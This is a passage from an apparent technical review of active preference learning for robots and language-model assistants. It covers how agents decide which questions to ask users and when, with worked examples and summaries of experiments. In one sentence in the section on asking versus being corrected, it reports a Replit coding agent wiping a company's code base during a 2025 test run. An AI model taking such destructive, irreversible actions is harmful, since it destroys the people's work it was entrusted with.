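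Boutilier gives a larger example. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and a person likes two neighbouring ones, but the system starts with no information about which two. The outcomes that the person likes are worth about 0.95 each and the other four about 0.05. The system can choose a gamble that leads to either of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. At the start, every gamble has an expected value of 0.35. If an answer reveals one outcome that the person likes, two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725, still less than the safe outcome. No single question therefore has any value, and a myopic system asks nothing and recommends the safe outcome. If the answers are free of error, however, two or three questions identify the pair and raise the expected value to 0.95. That is 0.2 more than the safe outcome, and since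 each question reduces the total by 0.02, asking them takes away at most 0.06.

### Why agents rarely plan the whole sequence

To value a series of questions correctly, the agent has to compare acting now with asking each possible question and continuing in the best way after each answer. If b stands for the agent's present beliefs, b_o for its beliefs after answer o, and c(q) for the price of question q, the value of being in that position is

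$$V(b)=\max\Big\{\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb E_b[U(\pi,\theta)],\;\;\max_q\Big[-c(q)+\sum_o P(o\mid q,b)\,V(b_o)\Big]\Big\}$$

This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the true state. The hidden state is the person's preferences, and each action is either a question or a final decision. The myopic calculation replaces V(b_o) with the value of acting immediately after the answer, so it leaves out any later questions.

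The exact calculation quickly becomes too large. With 20 possible questions and two answers to each, there are 40 combinations of question and answer at every step. Looking five questions ahead gives about 100 million possible histories, and looking ten ahead gives about 10¹⁶. Some histories lead to the same beliefs, but when preferences can vary continuously, so can the beliefs, and the agent cannot list them all. The agent also needs the best policy for each set of beliefs, and finding it may itself be a hard reinforcement learning problem. Biyik and colleagues note that choosing questions optimally is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

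Boutilier approximated V in advance so that the system could respond quickly during the interview. The approximation took over three hours on a computer of the time, for a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions. Choosing each question then took a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was so rough that the system often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

Most practical systems therefore use myopic values. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), for example, robots ask during a task when the expected value of information (EVOI) exceeds a threshold. Cohn and colleagues prove that the myopic choice is optimal if the agent can ask exactly one question and then never changes its policy again.

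In a later experiment, Cohn and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated grid with 441 squares and let it ask up to five questions about which way to move. A program answered in place of the operator. They compared EVOI with Active Sampling, a method that asks about the square where the best action is most uncertain. EVOI chose the better first question at all four discount factors tested, and it usually stayed ahead afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, Active Sampling had the better policy after the fourth and fifth questions, even though its questions were less useful individually.

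## Which question to ask, and whether people can answer it

Calculating the EVOI of every possible question is impractical when each policy takes hours to train, so most systems choose questions using a score that is faster to compute, usually some measure of the agent's uncertainty. This can lead them to choose a question that people can't answer, or one whose answer makes no difference to what the agent does.

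### Disagreement, volume removal and information gain

One cheap score is the disagreement among several reward predictors (an ensemble), which Christiano and colleagues used to pick clips. Each predictor i estimates the probability P_i that a person would prefer the first clip of a pair, and the agent asks about the pairs with the highest variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_i\big[P_i(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)\big]$$

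Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues used for robots in 2017 and MORAL later adopted, favours questions whose answers should rule out the most hypotheses about the person. If P(o | q) is the probability that the agent gives to answer o, averaged over its hypotheses, the expected amount removed is

$$1-\sum_o P(o\mid q)^2$$

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, argue for information gain instead. They write it as the difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

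$$H(o\mid q)-\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(o\mid q,\theta)\big]$$

H is entropy, which for a two-way choice runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The first term measures how unsure the agent is of the person's answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the preferences they might have.

The table scores three questions that the robot in the hall could ask. It assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and treats each hypothesis as one member of an ensemble. For the last question, suppose the user likes waiting by the door 5 units more than waiting by the window, or the reverse, and that neither is ever worth more than 7 units.

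| Question | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd or crowd (the same clip twice) | 0 | 0.500 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Crowd or detour | 0.193 | 0.493 | 0.71 bits | 0.87 |
| Wait by the door or by the window | 0.243 | 0.500 | 0.94 bits | 0 |

Volume removal ranks a choice between two identical clips above the only useful question. Someone who sees the same clip twice can only pick at random, so the robot cannot predict the answer, and the formula treats that randomness as if it were real uncertainty about the user. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question with K options can score above 1 − 1/K and that K identical options always reach this limit. They think volume removal works in practice only because the search tends to settle on another question before it finds one with identical options.

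The same problem can arise when the options are not identical. In an example from the same paper, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal splits the range in half by asking whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. An accurate answer would eliminate half of the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two options.

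Information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's uncertainty. For the identical clips, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. For the crowd and the detour, it is 0.99 − 0.28 = 0.71, because either kind of user would find the choice fairly easy. Disagreement also gives the identical clips a score of zero, since every predictor puts the probability at one half. But all three scores are higher for the question about where to wait, which cannot change the robot's route, than for the question about the crowd.

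Choosing questions by information gain, without considering the decision, occasionally helps. A myopic robot in the hall never asks for an answer that is right only 70% of the time, even though two such answers together would be worth asking for. A robot that follows information gain would ask, because each answer carries 0.12 bits. Information also has diminishing returns, because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. Bıyık and colleagues use this to prove that an agent choosing one question at a time gets at least 95% of the information from the best possible sequence if it asks about three times as many questions. The guarantee applies to information about the reward, not to the quality of the resulting policy.

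### Testing whether the questions are easier

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on a simple mathematical system and on simulated driving, object-tossing and reaching tasks, using 100 randomly chosen reward functions. Information gain learned faster in all four. It still learned faster when the simulated users could also answer "about equal", an option that stops identical clips from being the best choice for volume removal. In the version they tested, a user shown two equally good clips chooses "about equal" 46% of the time.

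They also ran studies with 15 people on the driving and tossing tasks and 12 people on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced which question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in driving and tossing they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. Volume removal produced several pairs people could not tell apart.

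This advantage is partly due to how weak volume removal is. In the simulations, users made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones. Information gain also depends on its response model to predict which questions people will find easy, and a poor model can wrongly predict that a hard question is easy.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) deals with questions like the one about where to wait. Its method, IDRL, chooses questions that help show which policy is better, rather than learning the reward everywhere.

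In the paper's example, a robot collects food for a person in a small gridworld and has time for only four moves. It does not know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, but it can ask for a rating of each. Either of two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the difference in value between them is the value of the apple minus the value of the corn. The robot needs only those two ratings, while a method that tried to learn the whole reward would ask for all four. If the robot's uncertainty about each food has a variance of 1 and the ratings are exact, the difference between the routes starts with a variance of 2. Rating the apple reduces this to 1, and then rating the corn reduces it to zero. Rating the cherry or the pear would leave it at 2.

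The general method has four steps:

1. The agent samples several reward functions from its posterior and finds a good policy for each. These are its candidate policies.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return it is most uncertain about.
3. It asks the question that should tell it most about that difference.
4. It updates the posterior and repeats the process. When the questions run out, it trains a final policy on the average reward.

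If Ĝ(π) stands for the agent's beliefs about the return of policy π, and I for information gain, steps 2 and 3 are

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\big)$$

$$q^*=\arg\max_q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,o\mid q\big)$$

In the hall, the robot must choose between the route through the crowd and the detour. Asking where the user would rather wait wouldn't help it choose, so it asks about the crowd.

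Lindner and colleagues considered a more direct target, the identity of the best policy, but keeping probabilities for every possible policy is intractable. This target would also waste questions on distinguishing policies that are almost equally good. Measuring information about the difference in return between policies avoids both problems and comes close to EVOI, but the result is still in bits, so the robot cannot use it to decide whether an answer is worth the time it takes.

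#### What the experiments found

The clearest gains were with two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", which had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The agent could ask a program for 20 ratings of short clips of movement. The table shows how far the final policy's return fell below that of a policy trained on the true reward, so lower is better.

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
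|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions along the entire corridor. IDRL started with questions about clips near the starting point and moved further along as its policy improved. It found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

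The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In a driving simulator, IDRL did only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural networks and gave it 1,400 simulated comparisons on each of eight standard movement tasks. On average it learned faster than the methods it was tested against, but on a few tasks, including one with a running "cheetah", it did worse than asking random questions.

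Candidate policies also make the method slow. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours with frequent updates, while the comparison methods took two or three. A single update cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but much of the benefit disappeared. The extra computing is worthwhile if people's time is scarce and computing is plentiful. It is less worthwhile if the robot will later work somewhere else, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, because the pear that was out of reach in one building may be on the shortest path in the next.

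### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why carefully chosen questions often do little better than random ones. Many agents store past experience in a replay buffer and pick the clips for their questions from it. Much of that experience comes from earlier, worse policies. An agent that has learned not to walk into walls may still ask people to compare two clips in which it does so. The answer improves the reward model for situations the agent no longer encounters, but does little to improve its current policy.

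Researchers ran PEBBLE on a task in which an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal, choosing questions either at random or by disagreement. Both methods often picked clips from parts of the square where the agent rarely went under its current policy.

Hu and colleagues instead draw pairs at random from the ten most recent trajectories. The agent also takes half of its training data from recent experience, so that it practises where people have just given feedback, and it cuts each compared pair into 20 shorter pairs to get more training data from each answer. In tests with scripted answers on six movement tasks and three manipulation tasks, the method clearly outperformed PEBBLE and a more elaborate successor on all the movement tasks with the same number of answers. Taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer made the results worse.

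This cannot fully explain the poor record of choosing questions by disagreement. Christiano and colleagues took their clips from the policy they were training, so their questions were up to date, but choosing by disagreement still did worse than choosing at random on some tasks.

Asking only about recent behaviour is also risky, as the residual model's failure in the tomato gridworld showed. A robot that always takes the detour will never learn from clips of its own behaviour that its user is happy in crowds. IDRL's candidate policies partly address this because they include behaviour that the agent does not currently show but that might turn out to be best. When Lindner and colleagues stopped drawing questions from the candidates, performance usually fell, although on one task it improved.

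### OPRIDE and learning from ten answers

An agent can also learn from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the world. It cannot show people anything new, but it can search the recordings for the most useful pair to compare. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this setting that gets good results from about ten answers per task.

The agent trains several reward functions on different samples of the answers, and then a value function V for each, which estimates the long-run return. It asks about the two trajectories that maximise

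$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

Suppose one value function assigns two trajectories values of 9 and 4, and another assigns them 5 and 7. The score is (9 − 5) − (4 − 7) = 7, and a person's answer will support one function over the other. If the second function had assigned them 12 and 7, the score would be zero, because both functions would place the first trajectory 5 points above the second, even though they assign each trajectory a different value.

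After the last answer, the agent labels all the recordings with the average of its reward functions and trains a policy on them. Where the value estimates vary most, it uses a smaller discount factor so that errors in the learned reward affect its long-term plans less.

Yang and colleagues gave every method ten queries per task. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, the average scores were 67.3 for OPRIDE (the paper's table prints 65.3, which does not match its rows), 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for a method based on disagreement. On six maze tasks, the averages were 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1, in the same order. The disagreement method did best on one manipulation task, pulling a lever, with 63.2 against 51.8.

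These comparisons mix the choice of questions with the change to the discount factor. A further test on seven manipulation tasks kept the discount rule the same and changed only the questions. Random questions averaged 58, questions chosen by disagreement 57, and OPRIDE's questions 83. Disagreement did worse than random questions on four of the seven tasks. Most of OPRIDE's lead over random questions came from two tasks. It scored 79 against 14 on inserting a peg and 79 against 29 on sweeping, but led by only half a point on a button-pressing task.

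Some of the scores also depend little on people's answers. An agent that learns from recordings tends to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so it can do well even with a meaningless reward. With the reward set to zero everywhere, the agent scored 57.5 on a pushing task, almost as high as OPRIDE's 59.1. It scored only 29 on the sweeping task, so the questions mattered a great deal there.

### Asking about what the first lesson missed

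If a person has already shown a robot what to do, the robot can look for what the demonstration left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. An apple is also on the table. A robot using ordinary Bayesian learning would treat all the movements as equally deliberate, and might infer that the person doesn't mind the mug passing close to people or cares strongly about the apple.

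The robot instead sorts the features into three groups, using a statistical test on the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is relevant. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about distance from people and starts again there with a flat prior, and assumes the weight on the apple is close to zero. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is then about people, so it asks about them when it chooses questions by ordinary information gain.

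In two simulated kitchen and desk scenes, Merker and colleagues left out one or two of the four relevant features in every possible combination. Compared with standard information gain, the new prior raised the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. The method depends on sorting the features correctly, because a robot that wrongly classifies a feature as neglected discards good information and needs extra answers to recover it.

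The robot can also tell the person what to concentrate on, such as its distance from people. It then assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but performance later declined. The robot could learn from the answers that the person cared about distance, but it could not learn how much distance mattered compared with the laptop.

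In a user study of the coffee task, twelve people answered ten questions for each of two neglected features under four conditions, with and without the new prior and with and without explanations. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the workload, but people did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help. The researchers had told everyone the four aims of the task and given the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study didn't test how well the robot finds gaps by itself or learns a person's own preferences.

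The same approach could work with a baseline objective. The robot in the hall could keep the baseline's weights on speed and collisions, provided those are right, and start with a flat prior on crowds.

### Language models

All these experiments used robots, driving, games or simple simulations, so they do not show how much the same criteria help in training a language model, where some of the conditions are different. Hu and colleagues point out that any method based on an ensemble may need too much computation when each reward model is a large language model. Yang and colleagues reduce the computation by letting their reward functions share every layer of a neural network except the last. Query-policy misalignment should matter less if people compare responses that the current model has just written, but it can return if the developer collects all the comparisons in advance and the model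 then changes. In either case, some questions may still have no bearing on the final policy, because two reward models may disagree strongly about a pair of responses that the trained model would never give.

### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

All the criteria that use a response model inherit its assumptions. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that people add up the reward they see in each clip, a quantity called the partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones:

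$$\text{partial return}=\sum_t r_t,\qquad \text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

V\* is the best return achievable from a state, and Q\* is the best return achievable after taking a particular action there.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin it collects and gains 50 for reaching its destination, six moves away. In one clip, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, so its partial return is −3 + 2 = −1. In a second clip, it makes three moves straight towards the destination, so its partial return is −3. If people judge by partial return, they will choose the first clip 88% of the time. But the van in the first clip is now nine moves from its destination and can finish with at most −1 + 41 = 40 points. The van in the second clip can finish with 44. The first clip therefore has a regret of 4 and the second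 has none, so people who judge by regret will choose the second clip 98% of the time.

The same preferences can therefore produce opposite answers, and a robot with the wrong model of how people answer will misread them. If it assumes partial return, it will take a vote for the direct route as evidence that people dislike coins. In the hall, the robot heads away from its destination for the first two seconds of a detour, and a user who approves of this may do so only because they recognise a good plan.

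Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. Asking about complete routes would remove much of the problem, although they would take longer to watch.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

A designer can look for a preference model that fits people's answers, or try to influence people to answer as a given model predicts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing the latter in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game much like the example above. They taught every participant the game's rules and rewards before asking for comparisons.

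The first experiment displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, with about 40 people in each group. This moved people's answers significantly towards whichever model the display supported. A real system could not display these values, because it would need to know the reward already.

Another experiment trained people to calculate either partial return or regret, with ten people per group. The training also worked for both models, but when people had to apply it to a new game, it worked only for partial return. People trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the untrained group's answers were already fairly close to the regret model.

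The simplest method was to change the wording of the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved answers significantly towards regret instead.

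The learned rewards improved in most of these experiments, but a closer fit to the response model did not always produce a better reward. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the robot learned a worse reward from their answers than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what partial-return comparisons can reveal. The samples were also selective, because the researchers discarded the answers of 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment for failing checks of attention or understanding.

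Whether it is acceptable to shape answers like this depends on whether it changes people's underlying reward or only how they express it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how they express it. In the game the two are easy to tell apart, because the researchers supplied the reward. They are harder to tell apart for a person in a hall who has never thought about robots and forms a preference while answering. People also adjust their answers for their own reasons. The same paper cites studies in which annotators overrode their own judgement because they knew they were training an AI system.

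Explaining what a question means is reasonable, since "Which do you prefer?" leaves people to guess whether they should judge the plan or the result. An instruction that keeps people from reporting something they care about is harder to defend. If a robot tells its user to consider only distance, the user cannot object that it moved too suddenly. A designer who uses such instructions can at least show people the finished robot's behaviour and ask whether they are happy with it, without telling them what to look for.

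## Deciding when to ask during a task

Most of the methods in the previous section choose questions during training, when the agent can wait for an answer and then train again. A robot that is already crossing the hall can't do that. If it asks too early, it may ask about a choice it never has to make, and if it asks too late, it may already be in the crowd. It also has to act on the answer immediately.

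Myers and colleagues designed their EVOI threshold for this situation. In each question, the robot asks a person to choose between two actions it could take next.

### Training in advance for many possible users

The robot does all its training before it meets the user. The researchers create many versions of a task, each with its own reward function, and train the robot to estimate the value of every action in every version. In their driving simulator, the versions reflect different preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and the distance to the car in front. The action value Q(s, a; θ) is the robot's expected return if it takes action a in state s and afterwards acts as well as possible for a user with preferences θ.

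Once it is at work, the robot keeps a posterior over θ. If it has no better prior, it starts by treating all the versions it trained on as equally likely. At each step it does the following:

1. It lists pairs of actions it could ask about. The simulated car can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing, which makes ten pairs.
2. For each pair, it works out how either answer would change its posterior, and how much better it could then act.
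3. If the highest EVOI exceeds the threshold c, it asks that question and updates its posterior.
4. It takes the action with the highest average value under the posterior.

Suppose the car is stuck behind a slower one and has no lane to its left. An aggressive driver would move right and overtake, while a calmer one would slow down. The value of each choice depends heavily on the kind of driver, so the car asks. On an empty road it would have little reason to ask, because most drivers would want the same thing.

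The response model is a version of Bradley–Terry that compares action values:

$$P(a_1\succ a_2\mid s,\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a_2;\theta)-Q(s,a_1;\theta)]\big)}$$

The researchers set β to 10, so a person picks the better action 73% of the time when its value is 0.1 higher and more than 99% of the time when its value is 0.5 higher. Both actions start from the same state, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in value. Under this model, people therefore judge the decision rather than the immediate reward, which is closer to how Knox and colleagues found that people answer.

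The robot learns the action values before the task, so a person's answer changes only the weights the robot gives them. The car stores 100 trained sets of values and needs no retraining during a trip.

A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so it considers only a random sample of pairs of actions. When it isn't asking, it averages the movements that would be best for each possible user. But if the posterior is split evenly between users who want it to pass somebody on the left and users who want it to pass on the right, the average movement goes straight at that person.

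### Two errors that may partly cancel

The calculation is too optimistic because its action values are computed as if the robot were about to learn which user it has and would behave perfectly for that user after its next action. It is also too pessimistic, because the myopic EVOI leaves out any further questions the robot could ask on this trip.

Suppose the robot in the hall has to go down a short corridor before it reaches the fork between the route through the crowd and the detour. Going down the corridor is worth 10 for an easy-going user and 8 for a wary one, so the robot values it at 9. It has no reason to ask yet, since it would go the same way for either user. At the fork, the crowd is worth 6 on average and the detour 8, and a perfect answer is worth 1. The robot asks there if the threshold is below 1.

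A robot that never asks would take the detour and get 8, so the value of 9 was too high for it. If the robot instead asks at the fork and gets a perfect answer, 9 is too high only by the query cost. Myers and colleagues argue more generally that action values are most inflated where the best policies for different users will later differ, which is also where the robot is likely to ask.

The argument fails if nobody is there to answer. If the user had left before the robot reached the fork, the robot should have taken the side exit, which was worth 8.5 to everyone. The cancellation also doesn't help with questions that are useful only in combination, such as the two 70%-accurate questions about shops and trains, because the robot never asks the first one. Myers and colleagues leave for future work a theoretical analysis of how the two errors interact.

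### A problem with the published formula

The formula that Myers and colleagues print for EVOI does not match the method they describe. In the notation used so far, it comes to

$$\sum_o P(o\mid q)\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_a Q(s,a;\theta)\,\Big|\,o\Big]\;-\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_a Q(s,a;\theta)\Big]$$

Because the maximum is inside the average here, the formula uses the best action for each possible user, as if the robot already knew which user it had. An answer from the user therefore can't improve the choice of action.

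With exact Bayesian updating, the result is zero for every question. An answer changes how likely each θ is, but not the value of the best action for that θ. Averaged over the possible answers, the posteriors equal the original probabilities, so the first term equals the second. In the hall, the second term is the average of 10 and 8, or 9. After an answer that is right 80% of the time, the average becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 if the answer is "easy-going" and 8.4 if it is "wary". The two answers are equally likely, so the first term is also 9.

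The usual definition averages first and then takes the maximum, which gives the same question a value of 0.2, as before. This definition also fits the paper's verbal description of the expected improvement in the value of the robot's action.

The derivation in the appendix starts from the same mistaken quantity, so the error is more than a misplaced symbol. But the experiments can hardly have used the printed formula. The car asked only when the value exceeded 0.05, and with 100 possible users it could update its posterior exactly. Under the printed formula it would therefore never have asked anything, but it asked roughly eight questions. The software most likely used the usual definition of EVOI. This is an inference from the results, since the project page for Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) describes EVOI in words and gives no corrected formula.

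### Tests with drivers and a robot arm

The researchers compared their method with one that asked at random moments and one that asked when the value of the best action was very uncertain. Both alternatives normally asked about the two actions with the highest average values. The researchers tuned all three methods to ask similar numbers of questions in the driving simulator.

Twenty-two people took part in the user study. Each stated a preferred lane, a preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and which of the two mattered more. They then answered questions during five trips with each method, in random order and without knowing which method was which. Afterwards they rated five statements about the car on a seven-point scale.

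| Measure | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Same question as the step before | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.94% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Asked at important points | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Offered reasonable options | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| Asked intelligent questions | 4.86 | 4.27 | 3.55 |
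| Adapted to the person | 5.32 | 5.05 | 4.23 |
| Drove as the person wanted | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |

EVOI scored significantly higher than random questions on all five ratings, but significantly higher than the uncertainty method only on asking at important points. People noticed that the questions came at better moments, but the study doesn't establish that they thought the car drove better as a result. The speed figures favour EVOI, although they include only the people who cared more about speed than about lanes. The lane figures have standard errors of 5 to 10 percentage points, so those differences may be due to chance.

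Most of the uncertainty method's questions repeated the previous one. A person's answer may do little to reduce the variance that triggered the question, and if the situation hasn't changed, the car asks again. A simple rule against repetition might have made the method much more competitive, but it would not have fixed its other weakness. In a set of small gridworlds where the agent had to find an unknown goal, the method did worse than asking at random. The agent could reach any of the possible goals, so the value of its best action varied little between them, even at a junction where it didn't know which way to turn. Because the method is deterministic, an agent that didn't ask at such a point could stay stuck there without ever asking.

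In the gridworlds, similar thresholds also produced similar numbers of questions. Once c fell below about 0.0012, the agent began to score more than 0.5 and asked between five and ten questions in all three layouts. A threshold tuned in one building might therefore work in a similar one if the rewards keep the same scale.

The researchers also had a simulated arm push a block to a place that only a simulated expert knew. EVOI again led to higher scores with fewer questions. They then moved the policies to a real Fetch robot, which pushed a cup to the chosen place from starting positions where the method had succeeded in simulation. The test shows that the movements transfer to a physical arm, but it gives little evidence about whether people could answer an arm's questions, because the expert was still a program.

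People may find some questions hard to answer. A choice between slowing down and overtaking is easy to understand, but a choice between two slightly different settings of a robot arm's joints is not. Myers and colleagues suggest showing people a simulation of both movements.

Their method also assumes that people answer instantly. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 75 to 125 metres in the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' participants needed to answer. By then the gap in the next lane may have closed. The problem is inherent in the method because EVOI tends to peak just when the robot has to commit to an action. Myers and colleagues propose predicting the EVOI of questions several steps ahead, which would let the robot in the corridor ask before it reached the fork.

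### Asking first or being corrected afterwards

A user who sees the robot set off towards the crowd can also tell it to stop. An agent that expects such corrections may do better to act without asking first.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include the possibility of later corrections when calculating whether to ask. Their method, REVOIR, is for assistants built on language models, which often get ambiguous requests. The value of asking is what the assistant estimates it could achieve once it has the answer, minus a penalty for the question and the answer. The value of acting is what it estimates it could achieve now, plus what it could gain by trying again after a correction, minus a penalty for the correction. The assistant asks only if the value of asking is higher.

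In the hall, suppose a question reduces the total by 0.25 and gets a perfect answer. Asking then gives an average of 9 − 0.25 = 8.75. If the robot instead heads for the crowd and a wary user stops it, reducing the total by 0.4, an easy-going user gets 10 and a wary one 7.6, which averages 8.8. Acting first is slightly better because every user has to answer the question, but only half of them need to correct the robot. With equal numbers of both types, asking is better only if a correction reduces the total by more than twice as much as a question does. If the wary user can't get the robot's attention until it is deep in the crowd, and the correction reduces the total by 2, acting first averages only 8.

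This reasoning depends on the user noticing the mistake and being able to reverse it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that wiped a company's code base during a test run in 2025, after which a correction would come too late to help much.

#### How REVOIR estimates the values

Myers and colleagues could train action values for a hundred kinds of driver, but nobody can list everything a user might mean by a sentence. REVOIR instead has a language model propose a few possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation, and it uses the scores as a rough posterior. To value a question, the system samples an intention, simulates the answer that a user with that intention would give, updates the scores and looks for the best action. The language model, given another prompt, estimates how well an action would satisfy each intention. The system correctly averages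 these estimates over the intentions before choosing the action with the highest average.

All of these estimates come from language models, and an error in any of them can make a question look better or worse than it is.

#### Ambiguous questions

One test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. A simulated user received the intended meaning of each question, and a language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the quality grades in 41 of 57.

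When the assistant's first answer was final, a version of REVOIR that used information gain and a method that kept asking until it was sufficiently certain both scored about as well as REVOIR. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, those two methods asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When the user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR gave more correct answers than any other method.

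An experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, tested how each method responded to the possibility of corrections. REVOIR asked fewer questions, and its combined number of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose for every other method because the assistants kept asking questions and received corrections as well.

The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the score for each question or correction. REVOIR came first when the penalty was above 0.008 per exchange without corrections, or above 0.002 with them. With no penalty, when asking more questions doesn't lower the score, it came second.

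#### Household tasks

The other test, ADAPT, puts an agent in a text-based simulation of a home with more than 230 objects. The agent has to do jobs, such as making an omelette, for a user with hidden preferences. The user might prefer non-dairy milk, for example, or want drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the final result satisfies.

When REVOIR was given examples of other users, it satisfied 58.8% of preferences for the types of user in those examples and 56.0% for new types. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% for the same two groups. This roughly matched an agent that always asked, but REVOIR asked an eleventh as many questions.

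With examples, REVOIR beat the agent that always asked by about six points. Asking fewer questions can't by itself provide more information, so this lead must come from the examples and from how REVOIR uses the answers. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started planning, whereas the other agents could ask during the task. The test therefore shows that REVOIR can stop once it has asked enough, but not that it can choose the right moment to ask partway through a task. Its calculation is also myopic, and it isn't designed to fully interleave questions with actions that leave part of the task unfinished.

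### Questions for a new user

The value of a question at the start of a task depends on what the agent can already guess about a new user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) describes a method, CAPE, that makes these guesses from other people's preferences. It first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. Suppose half of all users want detailed explanations, and that 80% of those users also want worked examples, compared with 30% of the rest. Before the agent asks anything, the probability that a new user wants worked examples is 0.55. If the agent asks whether the user wants detailed explanations, a yes raises this probability to 0.8 and a no lowers it to 0.3, although the question didn't mention examples.

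In the main tests, CAPE used Bayesian linear regression with about 12,000 parameters. After each answer, it updated its predictions for all the preferences and picked the next question using either information gain or the uncertainty of each prediction. After five questions, it passed a complete predicted profile to a language model, which wrote the response.

In one example from the paper, two users want to know why somebody might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both whether they like a conversational tone. The first user does, so CAPE asks about humour next. The second strongly dislikes a conversational tone, so CAPE asks about formal definitions and learns that this user wants them.

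Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. Each user cared about two to four of the many possible preferences and volunteered no information. In the table, 0 is the score of a response written with no information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's full profile.

| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense |
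|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained to ask with GRPO | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
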